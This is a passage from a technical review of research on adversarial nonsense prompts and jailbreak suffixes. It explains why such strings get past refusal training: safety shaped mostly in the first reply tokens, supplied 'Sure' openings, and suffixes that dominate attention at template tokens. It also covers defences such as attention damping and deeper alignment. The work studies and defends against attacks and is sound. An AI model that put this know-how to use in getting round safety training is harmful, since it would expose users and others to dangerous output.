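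On the two broad topics, changing the target text's stance at most weakened GPT-2's usual leaning. One search that used sentences denying human-caused climate change found a trigger that was better at producing acceptance of it than the best trigger from a search for acceptance. This is unexpected if a search moves toward the region of its target text. Perhaps GPT-2 represents the two stances too similarly for a trigger to separate them, or perhaps nearness to the target doesn't determine what the model writes.

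On the flat Earth and PizzaGate, the output did shift somewhat with the target's stance, though Heidenreich and Williams caution that too few of these texts were on topic to support broad conclusions. If the geometric account is right, supporting and opposing sentences should lie further apart on these topics than on vaccines and climate change, which would be easy to measure.

The 40 most frequent tokens in Heidenreich and Williams's flat-Earth triggers include "Hitler", "WTC" and "Illuminati", which have little to do with the shape of the Earth. The researchers suggest that these words come from the conspiratorial side of the discussion. If so, the search draws on words associated with the topic more broadly, which is roughly what a region of meaning would provide. This doesn't explain fragments like "fff", which are also on the list.

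### Why nearness is weak evidence

Shared vocabulary could produce much of the pattern. The flat-Earth trigger contains "earth" and "spherical", and the anti-vaccination trigger contains "vaccinated". Any reasonable measure of similarity would place these triggers near text on the same topic, even if they had no effect on the model. Shared vocabulary would also explain why the triggers lie near both stances, because people on both sides of the vaccine debate use many of the same words.

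The racist trigger is better evidence for the geometric account. It was much closer to racist text than to the positive sentences, which also name racial groups. However, ChatGPT wrote the positive sentences and every other group of sentences that was far from the trigger. Its tidy prose probably differs from the racist text in style as well as meaning, and GPT-2's vectors could reflect either difference.

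Averaging causes a different problem. GPT-2 computes the next token from only the final-layer vector at the last position. In a six-token trigger, the other five final-layer vectors in the average can't affect that token, because no later layer remains in which attention could pass them on. Averaging also weights every position equally, although moving the final word usually broke the trigger. The average still retains some information about order, because attention has already mixed earlier tokens into each vector.

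The average of a prompt's token vectors can still be a fair guide to what the prompt is about. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared ways of detecting harmful prompts from a model's vectors. Across three models, the average over all tokens scored 83.7 to 87.2, and the last token alone scored 86.3 to 89.3. But even if researchers can read a property from a vector, the model may not use that property to produce its output.

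Using the last position in the final layer wouldn't fix this, because that vector directly determines the next-token probabilities. Two prompts with similar continuations will tend to have similar vectors there, whatever happened in earlier layers, so the similarity could not explain why the continuations are similar.

Subhash and colleagues also describe measuring the triggers without a user's text, but a universal trigger has to work when other text is present. If a user adds 30 tokens to a six-token trigger, the trigger supplies only a sixth of the vectors in the average, and the user's words may move the prompt into a different region. The geometric account doesn't explain why the trigger would still work in that case.

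### Similar vectors, different outputs

If nonsense prompts worked because their vectors were close to those of English prompts, a nonsense prompt and an English prompt with similar vectors should usually produce the same output. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) tested this on two OPT models with prompts for retrieving facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. Each prompt was a fixed template that had to work for many places, so the nonsense prompts resemble universal triggers.

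The correlation between the similarity of two prompts' embeddings and how often the prompts elicited the same answer was 0.53 to 0.58 for pairs of English prompts, 0.54 to 0.64 for pairs of nonsense prompts, and 0.11 to 0.18 for pairs with one of each. Similarity therefore barely predicted agreement between an English prompt and a nonsense prompt, which is the comparison the geometric account relies on. The result doesn't directly refute that account, because Kervadec and colleagues compared embeddings, not final-layer vectors.

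They also cite *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), which studies a more extreme case where prompts are made of freely chosen vectors instead of real tokens. Such a prompt can be close to almost any chosen text in embedding space and still make the model perform an unrelated task. Real tokens allow much less freedom, but the case shows that the nearest readable text can be a poor guide to what a prompt does.

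In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token nonsense prompts that made LLaMA2-7B reproduce a given sentence. They compared these prompts with plain English requests to repeat the same sentences and with random tokens, using the last token's final-layer vector instead of an average. The three kinds of prompt formed separate clusters under UMAP, so nonsense prompts did not group with the English prompts that elicited the same text. However, the English prompts all began with the same instruction, which would draw them together anyway.

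This seems to conflict with the cluster that Subhash and colleagues found, but they had only four triggers, too few for UMAP to link them only to one another. Cherepanova and Zou had a few hundred successful nonsense prompts. They also found that a nonsense prompt shared only about two tokens with its target on average, and that sharing more did not significantly affect its success. Shared vocabulary may therefore explain why some triggers lie near their targets without explaining why triggers work.

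### A control that would separate the explanations

A better test would compare strings that contain the same words but have different effects, such as the 24 orderings of the racist trigger that Subhash and colleagues tried. If the 6 that worked lay closer to racist text than the 18 that failed, vocabulary could not be the reason. If all 24 lay equally close, nearness would not explain why only 6 worked. The comparison sentences should match in length and style, and the vectors should come from the last position in the middle layers, without UMAP. Shuffling tokens is an easy way to make suitable strings from other triggers. In *FlipJev* (2026), shuffling the tokens of universal suffixes cut their success rate from 46% to zero.

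Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used a control close to this one, but matched strings by effect rather than vocabulary. For each English prompt, they searched for a nonsense prompt that produced nearly the same continuations, using 17 models of up to 3 billion parameters. A simple classifier could tell the English prompts from the nonsense ones using a few coordinates of the last token's vector. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at separating English prompts from random ones, which should have been easy.

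To see how a nonsense prompt and its English counterpart come to produce the same output, Melamed and colleagues converted the last token's vector at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for each pair began alike, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In models without that training, which GPT-2 resembles, the predictions tended to differ more in the early layers but also converged late. Similarity in the final layer therefore doesn't show that a model represented the nonsense as its English counterpart from the start.

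They also ran a causal test, setting the coordinates that best distinguished the two kinds of prompt to zero. This changed the output more than zeroing random coordinates did, so the model does use them. But in most layers it affected English and nonsense prompts about equally, so the output does not seem to depend on these coordinates more when the prompt is nonsense.

The corresponding causal test for the geometric account would be to copy the last token's vector from a middle layer while GPT-2 processes the trigger, then insert it while the model processes a harmless prompt. If the region matters, the inserted vector should produce racist text, and a vector from a failed ordering of the same words should not. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used this kind of substitution on triggers planted during training to change a model's output language. The attention heads (parallel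 units within an attention layer) that carried the trigger's effect partly overlapped with those that encode language in ordinary text.

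## Unreadable strings that models can still interpret

Duan and colleagues argue that an unreadable string can carry a specific message, such as the fact that a certain company launched a certain product, and that models can recover the message well enough to answer questions about it. This is a stronger claim than that a trigger only lies in the same region of meaning as the text it elicits, in which case it could convey little more than a rough topic. If Duan and colleagues are right, some triggers may be instructions that people can't read.

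### Strings that two models can translate back

To make such a string, Duan and colleagues start from an ordinary sentence $S$ and search for a string $x$ from which models can reconstruct it:

$$\arg\max_{x} \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t).$$

Here $M$ runs over two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B, and $t$ over reconstruction tasks, such as translating the string into natural language. $P_M(S \mid x, t)$ is the probability that the model outputs exactly $S$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a string must work on both models to score well. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 give a product of 0.00009, while 0.1 for each model gives 0.01.

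The search begins by shuffling the words of $S$ and inserting exclamation marks at random. Each model then uses gradients to propose single-token replacements, and both models score all the candidates. In one example, the search turned the sentence "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week" into a mix of code and German-looking fragments that still contains "stock", "price", "last", "Inc.", "20%" and "Gold-Mine". The word "increased" is gone, and it is hard to see how a model could tell from the rest that the price rose rather than fell.

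The search optimized the strings for translation, so success at translation proves little. The more interesting test used the strings as background for questions in plain English. Duan and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first is based on 100 facts that GPT-3.5 invented, such as "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative", so that models couldn't answer from memory. Usually one question asks what the company did and another asks for its name, and an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected keywords. The second set has 100 easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. A model can't just copy their answers from the text.

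The table gives average accuracy for the two models used in the search and for five others (Gemma 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3).

| Questions | Models | Original text | Shuffled text | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts | Others | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic | Used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
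| Arithmetic | Others | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

On arithmetic, the five other models did better with the optimised strings than Mistral and Vicuna, the two models used to find them. The five are mostly stronger models, and they also did better with the original text. Still, if the strings worked by exploiting quirks of Mistral and Vicuna, they should have worked best on those two models.

### What the shuffled text controls for

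Many of the original words remain in the optimised strings, so 0.80 overstates what the search achieved. Anyone who spots "EcoGardens" among the code fragments can name the company. The search starts from the shuffled text, which contains all the original words in random order with special characters mixed in. The score for that text therefore measures how well a model can do with leftover words, and only the improvement on that score is due to the search.

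The improvement is 26 points on the invented facts and 27 on arithmetic. Shuffling had lowered the five models' scores by 44 and 61 points respectively, so the search recovered a little under 60% of the loss on the facts and a little under 45% on arithmetic. With only 100 arithmetic problems, each model's score has a standard error of up to 5 points, but the effect is real, because all seven models did better with the optimised strings than with shuffled text on both sets of questions.

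However, the size of the effect depends on the format. When the model received the string in one message and the question in the next, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on shuffled facts rose from 29% to 51%. The five models' average improvement on arithmetic shrank from 27 points to 18.

It's less clear what the search adds. It may simply put some words back into a useful order, but Duan and colleagues don't report how closely the order in the strings follows the original. In at least one case the search didn't restore the order. The sentence "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms" became a string in which "14" comes right before "starfish". To count the arms, a model has to compute 7 × 5 + 14 = 49, but if it pairs the numbers as they appear in the string, it may get 7 × 14 + 5 = 103. Mistakes like this could explain why arithmetic suffered more than the simple facts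 did.

A second control kept the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens, in their original order, with or without random tokens in between. Even with 70% of the tokens, four models solved only 12% to 28% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 41% to 75% with the optimised strings. This comparison favours the optimised strings, because removing one number can make a problem unsolvable. In the printed example, the 70% version of the starfish sentence is missing the number 14.

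Duan and colleagues mention their most telling result only briefly, among the limitations. When they barred the original words from both the starting string and the replacements, performance was much worse, though they give no figures. The surviving words therefore appear to carry much of the content, which would make the strings more like badly damaged English than a separate language.

### What happens to the noise

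To find out which tokens matter, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how far this moved the final-layer vector $h$ at the last position:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert h(x) - h(x \text{ without } x_i) \rVert.$$

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting a token that also appeared in the original sentence usually moved the vector further than deleting one that the search had added. The researchers conclude that models extract the keywords and filter out the rest.

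Filtering alone can't explain why models do better on these strings than on shuffled text, because a model that ignored the added tokens would be left with the original words in the wrong order. Either the search arranges the surviving words more helpfully than shuffling does, or some of the added tokens are useful. Deleting all the added tokens and asking the questions again would help settle which. The importance score can't settle it, because it measures how far a vector moves, and a large movement need not change the answer.

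Duan and colleagues also propose that models use the question to help work out the correct order of the keywords. They compared a model's internal vectors for the original and unreadable contexts, and found that the vectors became more alike as words from the question were added. But in these models a token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so a question can't alter the vectors of a context that precedes it. The comparison must therefore include vectors from the question, which is identical in both inputs, so the similarity would probably rise for any two contexts. The study lacks a control that compares two unrelated contexts followed by the same question.

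They also converted vectors from intermediate layers into words. For a context whose keywords were "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", the decoded words began "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice", which is closer to the original "Brandon sold 86 geckos last year". The model seems to have reordered the words, though a model trained to predict the next word might well produce "sold" after "He" anyway. In the other example they printed, the order hardly changed.

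### Training on unreadable instructions

If the strings preserve what an instruction asks for, they should also be usable as training data. Duan and colleagues tested this on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, used to turn a base model into one that follows instructions. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, because the search couldn't handle long ones, and replaced each with an unreadable version. They left the answers in English and trained three base models on these pairs.

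GPT-4o then compared these models' responses to new, readable instructions with those of the same base models trained on the readable (but also shortened) LIMA. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.71% of comparisons on average (the paper also gives 48.82% in one place), where 50% would mean the two kinds of training were equally good. Control models trained with random tokens or nothing in place of the instructions did much worse.

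The controls came closer on MixEval, a benchmark made up of questions with known answers. The table shows overall scores in percent.

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7 | 60.5 | 76.0 |
| Unreadable | 54.7 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Random tokens | 49.9 | 52.6 | 62.7 |
| Empty | 51.6 | 58.2 | 63.1 |

Unreadable instructions beat empty ones by nearly 12 points for the 70B model, but by only 2 to 3 points for the two smaller models. Evidently the smaller models could learn most of what this benchmark measures from the answers alone.

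Neither comparison includes shuffled instructions, the baseline that mattered most in the question-answering tests. The unreadable instructions presumably retain many of the original words, and a model may need only those words to connect an instruction with its answer. The result shows that the strings preserve enough of the instruction for training, but not that the search contributed anything.

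A further experiment suggests that the strings share features. After training on unreadable versions of GSM8K problems, four models solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on readable ones. The models had therefore learned something about unreadable strings in general, possibly just which kinds of fragment to ignore.

### Ordinary prompts with unreadable twins

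A string can also stand in for a whole prompt, without any plain question next to it. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that make a model respond as it would to a given English prompt. They measured the mismatch between the original prompt $p^*$ and a substitute $p$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$d(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)} \left[ \log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p) \right],$$

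where $r$ is a response that the model generates from the original prompt. The divergence is zero when the two prompts give every response the same probability.

For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 suggested the paraphrase "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a garbled string containing "of stars", with a divergence of 4.4. A typical response to the original prompt is therefore about 80 times less likely after the garbled string than after the prompt itself, and about 12 million times less likely after the paraphrase.

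The divergence depends on the exact wording of responses, so a paraphrase that leads to an equally good answer in different words gets a poor score. An unreadable string's better score therefore doesn't show that the model understands gibberish better than English. The best searches also started from GPT-4's readable suggestion and improved on it for about 92 of 100 prompts, whereas searches that started from arbitrary tokens beat it for only about 54.

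The twins also worked on other models. After finding 100 of them on Vicuna-7B, Melamed and colleagues gave them to various models and had GPT-4 rate how well the responses answered the original prompts. Vicuna-7B got the top mark on 71 of the 100, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. As with Duan's strings, this suggests that the twins aren't codes that only the source model can use. But they may work on other models largely because they contain recognisable words. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil", and a prompt made of those two words might do nearly as well.

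The odd-looking tokens have some effect on the output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, the output generally changed more for the twins than for ordinary prompts. They had expected the model to react to a few recognisable words in the twins and ignore the rest.

Rakotonirina and colleagues tried many replacements instead of one and got a more mixed result. Across 208 nonsense prompts, they were able to delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training data. Some tokens acted as keywords and had only a few working substitutes, usually related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Others were fillers, which the researchers couldn't delete but could swap for dozens or hundreds of unrelated tokens.

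Fillers would help reconcile the two studies. The model may need some token in a filler's position but depend little on which one, and a placeholder that is rare in ordinary text could be an unusually poor substitute. If so, the placeholder test makes fillers look more meaningful than they are. Fillers also complicate the idea that models filter out noise, since a token can be necessary without having a recognisable meaning.

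### Ordinary processing or a separate pathway

Models might interpret these strings with the same machinery they use for English, or training might have left them with another route from input to output. Kervadec and colleagues argue for a separate route, while Rakotonirina and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, argue that models process the strings in the ordinary way.

The evidence for a separate route comes from units inside the MLP of each layer. Kervadec and colleagues recorded which of these units their fact-retrieval templates activated in the two OPT models. They counted a unit as active for a template if its value was positive for more than 20% of the subjects they inserted into the template. The overlap between two templates is the number of units active for both, as a percentage of those active for at least one. If two templates each activate 100 units and share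 40, the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%.

The prompts were English templates, nonsense templates made of real tokens, or templates made of freely chosen vectors. Overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. The units most typical of nonsense templates responded largely to programming terms and unusual symbols, while those typical of English templates responded to well-formed words. But only four units in each OPT model met the criteria for being typical of nonsense templates, which is too few to form much of a pathway.

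Different active units don't necessarily mean a different way of processing. French text or computer code would presumably also activate different units from English, but that wouldn't show that the model had a second reading system. Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that optimised prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns, and that their tokens are rarer in the training data. This unusual vocabulary could by itself lower the overlap in active units. A fair comparison would need readable text with equally rare tokens.

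Causal evidence is also missing. Kervadec and colleagues didn't test whether switching off the units typical of nonsense would stop nonsense prompts from working while English ones still worked. The closest test is the zeroing experiment by Melamed and colleagues, which disturbed both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also ran the tests they had used on nonsense strings on ordinary English. They took fragments of Wikipedia text, about 39 tokens long on average, and deleted tokens for as long as Pythia-6.9B still produced the same continuation. They could shorten more than 99.5% of the fragments, and on average 61% of the tokens were unnecessary. The remaining text often looked like a list of disconnected words. Like the nonsense strings, the shortened fragments contained keywords and fillers, and they no longer produced the same continuation when shuffled.

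On this view, a model's response to an English sentence depends on relatively few of its words, and an unreadable prompt supplies similar cues without the grammar that people need. That would make gibberish prompts much less mysterious. However, the evidence is about behaviour, and deletions and swaps can have similar effects on a model's responses to both kinds of prompt even if the model processes them differently.

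The two sets of results are compatible. A nonsense prompt could activate unusual units in the early and middle layers and still produce its output through the same later layers as English, which would fit the late convergence that Melamed and colleagues found. The ordinary-processing account seems more likely to hold for prompts with recognisable keywords, since it also explains why replacing a keyword with a related word often leaves the output unchanged.

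On both accounts, the effect depends on training. Kervadec and colleagues repeated their search on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b with random weights, and in nearly all cases the resulting nonsense templates retrieved no correct facts. This counts against the simplest form of the null explanation, because an untrained network has as many possible input strings as a trained one.

### From one message to a trigger

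Duan and colleagues search for a new unreadable string for each sentence, and a string succeeds if models can recover that sentence from it. A universal trigger, by contrast, has to work on new requests, so at most it could contain an instruction that applies to all of them. Duan and colleagues provide evidence that an unreadable string can convey content, which the hidden-instruction account of triggers requires, but they don't show that any trigger works this way.

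The templates that Kervadec and colleagues studied are more like triggers. The search on OPT-1.3b produced "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" as a template for asking which continent a place belongs to. It goes between the name of the place and the model's answer. Across all the types of fact they tested, nonsense templates retrieved the correct answer 43% to 46% of the time, compared with about 29% for English ones. Such a template conveys a question that the model can apply to any place, so unreadable content can be reusable. This template is partly readable, though, since "Antarctica" strongly hints that the answer should be a continent.

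Suffix triggers must also overcome the model's training to refuse the requests they follow. If a suffix meant only "begin your answer with 'Sure'", the same instruction in plain English should work at least as well, unless being unreadable is an advantage. Cherepanova and Zou found it no harder to make a model produce harmful text with nonsense prompts than to make it produce harmless text, and suggest that safety training doesn't extend to inputs so unlike ordinary language. If so, an unreadable instruction could succeed where the readable version fails. But each of their prompts was for one target text, so this too is evidence about single messages.

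*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that some suffixes give a model's responses a recognisable style or format across many different requests. This is some evidence that suffixes themselves contain reusable content.

To test whether hidden content is enough to make a universal trigger, researchers could start with a known, harmless instruction such as "answer in French", search for an unreadable version using only the translation objective, and attach the result to hundreds of new questions. If models then answered in French, that would show hidden content is enough. The search would have to exclude "French" and closely related words, since that one word might be enough to produce French answers, and Duan's strings became much less effective once the original words were removed. Translating a successful suffix into English would be less informative and wouldn't settle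 whether it contains an instruction, because a model asked to translate gibberish may invent something plausible.

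## Suffixes that outweigh the request in the attention layers

A suffix trigger has to act on the reply through attention, whether it contains a hidden instruction or nothing meaningful. To study that step, Ben-Tov and colleagues used greedy coordinate gradient to find more than 1,000 suffix triggers for Gemma2-2B, a small chat model from Google, and measured how well each one worked on harmful instructions outside the search. Some were far more universal than others. Because all the strings came from the same search, gibberish alone can't explain why some worked better.

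One proposed explanation is that attention passes information from a strong suffix to the template tokens in place of information from the request, so the model starts its reply without the refusal the request would normally cause.

### Cutting and copying the route

A suffix can't change how the model represents the request, because the request comes first. It can affect the template tokens and, once the reply has begun, the reply's tokens directly.

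Attention knockout tests a route between tokens by setting the attention weights along it to zero. Because a token's attention weights must add up to 1, the remaining weights grow, so cutting off the suffix also strengthens the request. Suppose a template token gives a weight of 0.6 to the suffix, 0.1 to the request and 0.3 to everything else. With the suffix cut off, the request's weight rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, two and a half times its earlier value, and the weight on everything else rises to 0.75.

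In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the hidden representations of certain tokens, and writes them into a run on another prompt. If vectors from a successful attack turn a refusal into an answer, the information they contain is sufficient to cause the jailbreak. Patching therefore complements knockout, which cuts a route to test whether it is necessary.

From these interventions, Ben-Tov and colleagues concluded that the attack depends critically on information flowing from the suffix to the last template tokens before the reply, a mechanism they call shallow.

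Part of the knockout result follows from the model's architecture. The model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last template token. If no template token can attend to the suffix at any layer, the suffix can't influence that first token, and the model should begin its reply roughly as if the suffix weren't there. (The request is still further from the reply than usual, which could matter a little.) A complete knockout is therefore almost certain to restore the usual refusal. The attack could survive only if the suffix acted directly on later reply tokens and turned the refusal into an answer partway through. Blocking this attention in only some layers is more informative, because the architecture doesn't determine the result in advance.

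In patching experiments, copying the last template token's vector at the final layer is certain to reproduce the first token of the successful reply, so a copy from an earlier layer is better evidence. The two prompts should also contain the same request with different suffixes, because otherwise the copied vectors could contain information about the other request.

In a harder test, the researcher supplies "Sure, here's how" as the model's first words and then cuts the route. If a harmful answer still follows, the suffix was needed only to get that opening. If the model refuses instead, the template tokens must also hold information that the rest of the reply depends on, which is possible because every reply token can attend to them. The outcome depends heavily on how far the opening can make the model comply without any suffix.

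### How much the first words decide

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

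They then tried the base models, which have had no safety training. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies when the model wrote its own opening and when the researchers supplied it.

| Base model | Free opening | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6 | 14.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4 | 14.1 | 1.0 |

These models had not been trained to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts as a refusal nearly always continues as one. Safety training could therefore produce refusals mostly by making that opening more likely.

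To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer $y$ to each instruction $x$ and compared the trained model with its base model at every position $k$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

This is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, now between the two models' next-token predictions given the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer. For both model families, it was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones. Once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

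As the researchers supplied more tokens from the start of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Many harmful replies therefore need no suffix if the opening is supplied. But these openings came from real harmful answers, and their later tokens contained some of the content as well as agreement, so a bare "Sure" probably has less effect.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded on replies it writes itself. Once those replies almost always begin with a refusal, training rarely penalizes what the model would write after a different opening. The same weakness shows up when someone trains a safe model further on harmful examples. Six training steps on 100 such examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's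 rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

This makes the success of suffix triggers less surprising. The search optimizes only for an affirmative opening, and shallow safety training mainly affects the opening, so a model that begins by agreeing is likely to go on to give a harmful answer. Shallow training also explains why interfering with the template tokens is so effective, since the model predicts the reply's first token from the last of them.

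If this is right, training that reaches deeper into the reply should make suffixes less effective. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and report that it became more robust to both suffix triggers and supplied openings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead trained models in stages. In all three models, total suppression of unsafe tokens was about three times as large as with direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training a model to favour one reply over another. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. These models also resisted supplied openings better. The shallowness therefore seems to come from the usual training method, and a different method can reduce it.

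Models may also collect information about harmfulness at the template tokens, which is where Ben-Tov and colleagues found the suffixes having their effect. Correlational evidence for this comes from *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), in which researchers inserted the tokens that normally announce the model's turn into the middle of a reply, then tried to tell from the hidden representations whether the text was harmful. The inserted tokens gave a much clearer signal than the last token the model had written, and a clearer one than an inserted line break. The signal also grew stronger as the harmful reply went on, so a model can keep writing a harmful answer while its hidden representations increasingly distinguish that answer from a harmless one.

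### The dominance score

To measure how far a suffix outweighs the request, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. What attention adds at a template token is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to, so anyone can split the total by source. Write $c_T$ for the summed contributions from one group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, and $a$ for the total from all groups. The group's share is

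$$D(T) = \frac{c_T \cdot a}{a \cdot a}.$$

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −0.5) and everything else (0.5, 0.5). The total is (4, 1), and its dot product with itself is 16 + 1 = 17. The dot product of each contribution with the total is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 for the suffix, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for the request and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the rest. Dividing each by 17 gives shares of about 76%, 9% and 15%.

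The shares always add up to 1, but a single share can be negative or greater than 1. If one group contributes (5, 0) and another contributes (−1, 0), the total is (4, 0) and the shares are 1.25 and −0.25. A negative share means that the group's contribution makes the total smaller.

This is a better measure than attention weight alone, because a token's contribution is its weight multiplied by a transformed vector, and some of those vectors are very short. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. One with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, more than twice as much. (Subhash and colleagues had found no clear concentration of attention on triggers in DistilBERT, but that is a classifier, with no reply to begin.)

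In Gemma2-2B, the dominance of suffix triggers was about 1.5 times that of other types of suffix. The comparison matters because any text just before the template tokens might get a large share just by being close to them. If an ordinary suffix had a 40% share, a trigger would have 60%, and the share left for the request and everything else would fall from 60% to 40%. That is a large shift, though the request would still have some influence.

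A jailbreak is useless to an attacker unless the model answers the question, so the request must still influence some part of the reply. If a suffix erased every trace of the request, the reply would open affirmatively but contain nothing relevant after that. The reply's tokens can attend to the request directly, so the model could start without refusing and still pick up the subject a few words later. "Crowding out" should therefore mean only that the request loses influence over how the reply begins.

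### Does dominance explain universality?

More dominant suffixes tended to be more universal. At layer 20 of 26 in Gemma2-2B, the rank correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.62. A rank correlation is 1 if both measures rank the suffixes in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

More dominant suffixes tend to be more universal, but the link is loose. A correlation of 0.55 means that differences in dominance account for about 30% of the variation in universality rank. If both quantities are roughly bell-shaped, the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes works on more requests about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if dominance and universality were unrelated. The ends of the interval give about 66% and 72%.

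Measurement error could explain some of the other 70%, but probably only a small part, since each suffix was tested on hundreds of instructions. More of it may come from effects at other layers, or from what the suffix's contribution does, which its share doesn't measure.

The correlation might also have a common cause. Some runs of the search go better than others, and a suffix from a good run could be both more dominant and more universal. Only a causal test can show whether one property produces the other.

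Ben-Tov and colleagues damped the strongest contributions to the template tokens while the model processed an attack. On three models, this cut the attack success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, and slightly reduced the models' general ability. The example above shows why damping could work. If it shrinks the suffix's contribution from (3, 1) to (0.3, 0.1), the total becomes (1.3, 0.1), and the request's share rises from 9% to 35% although its own contribution hasn't changed. Making suffixes outweigh the request more strongly also raised their universality, by as much as five times in some cases.

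These interventions are better evidence than the correlation because changing dominance changed the attack's success in the expected direction. Dominance is therefore not only a by-product of a good search. Damping removed between 60% and 85% of the attack's success. The rest may remain because suffixes have a second way to work or because the damping was incomplete.

Damping might also make a model more cautious in general, in which case attacks would succeed less often whatever the suffix was doing. The small loss of ability suggests that damping doesn't broadly damage the model, but ability tests typically consist of harmless questions, and a model could do well on them while refusing more borderline requests than before. The suffixes also came from searches on undamped models. A search run with damping in place might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker contributions,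 which would show that dominance isn't required to defeat refusal.

### A property of the models or of the search

All of Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes come from greedy coordinate gradient, a search that may favour dominant strings. Its loss depends on the reply's opening, and a string of perhaps 20 tokens can change that opening most easily by making large contributions to the template tokens. Strings that contribute less might work just as well but never be found. If so, dominance would be a feature of the suffixes this search finds, and we'd learn less from it about how models handle requests in general.

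Attacks from other methods are the best test of this. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest to a replication. An attention sink is a token that gets far more attention from later tokens than other tokens do, whatever the text is about. The start-of-text token, punctuation marks and template tokens are often sinks. The researchers found that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it cut success by up to 84%. They report that the results hold for several models and suffix-based methods.

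Those percentages are relative changes in the most favourable case. With a 276% increase, an attack that works 20% of the time would work about 75% of the time. The study also measured sinks, which are slightly different from dominance. Sinks in ordinary text often have short transformed vectors, so they attract a lot of attention but contribute little, and a suffix token could be a sink without having much dominance. This difference is less of a concern because changing the influence of the suffix sinks did change the outcome. Together with Ben-Tov and colleagues' damping test, this is fairly good evidence that the attention effect isn't peculiar to one search method. The attacks were all suffixes, though, so the evidence doesn't cover other kinds of jailbreaks.

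Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied a wider range of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides greedy coordinate gradient, they used AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts; PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request; and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

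They looked at individual attention heads and scored each one by how much its output at the end of the instruction added to the model's refusal signal. They then compared the distributions of scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ for two kinds of input, using their overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(s), p_2(s)\big)\, ds.$$

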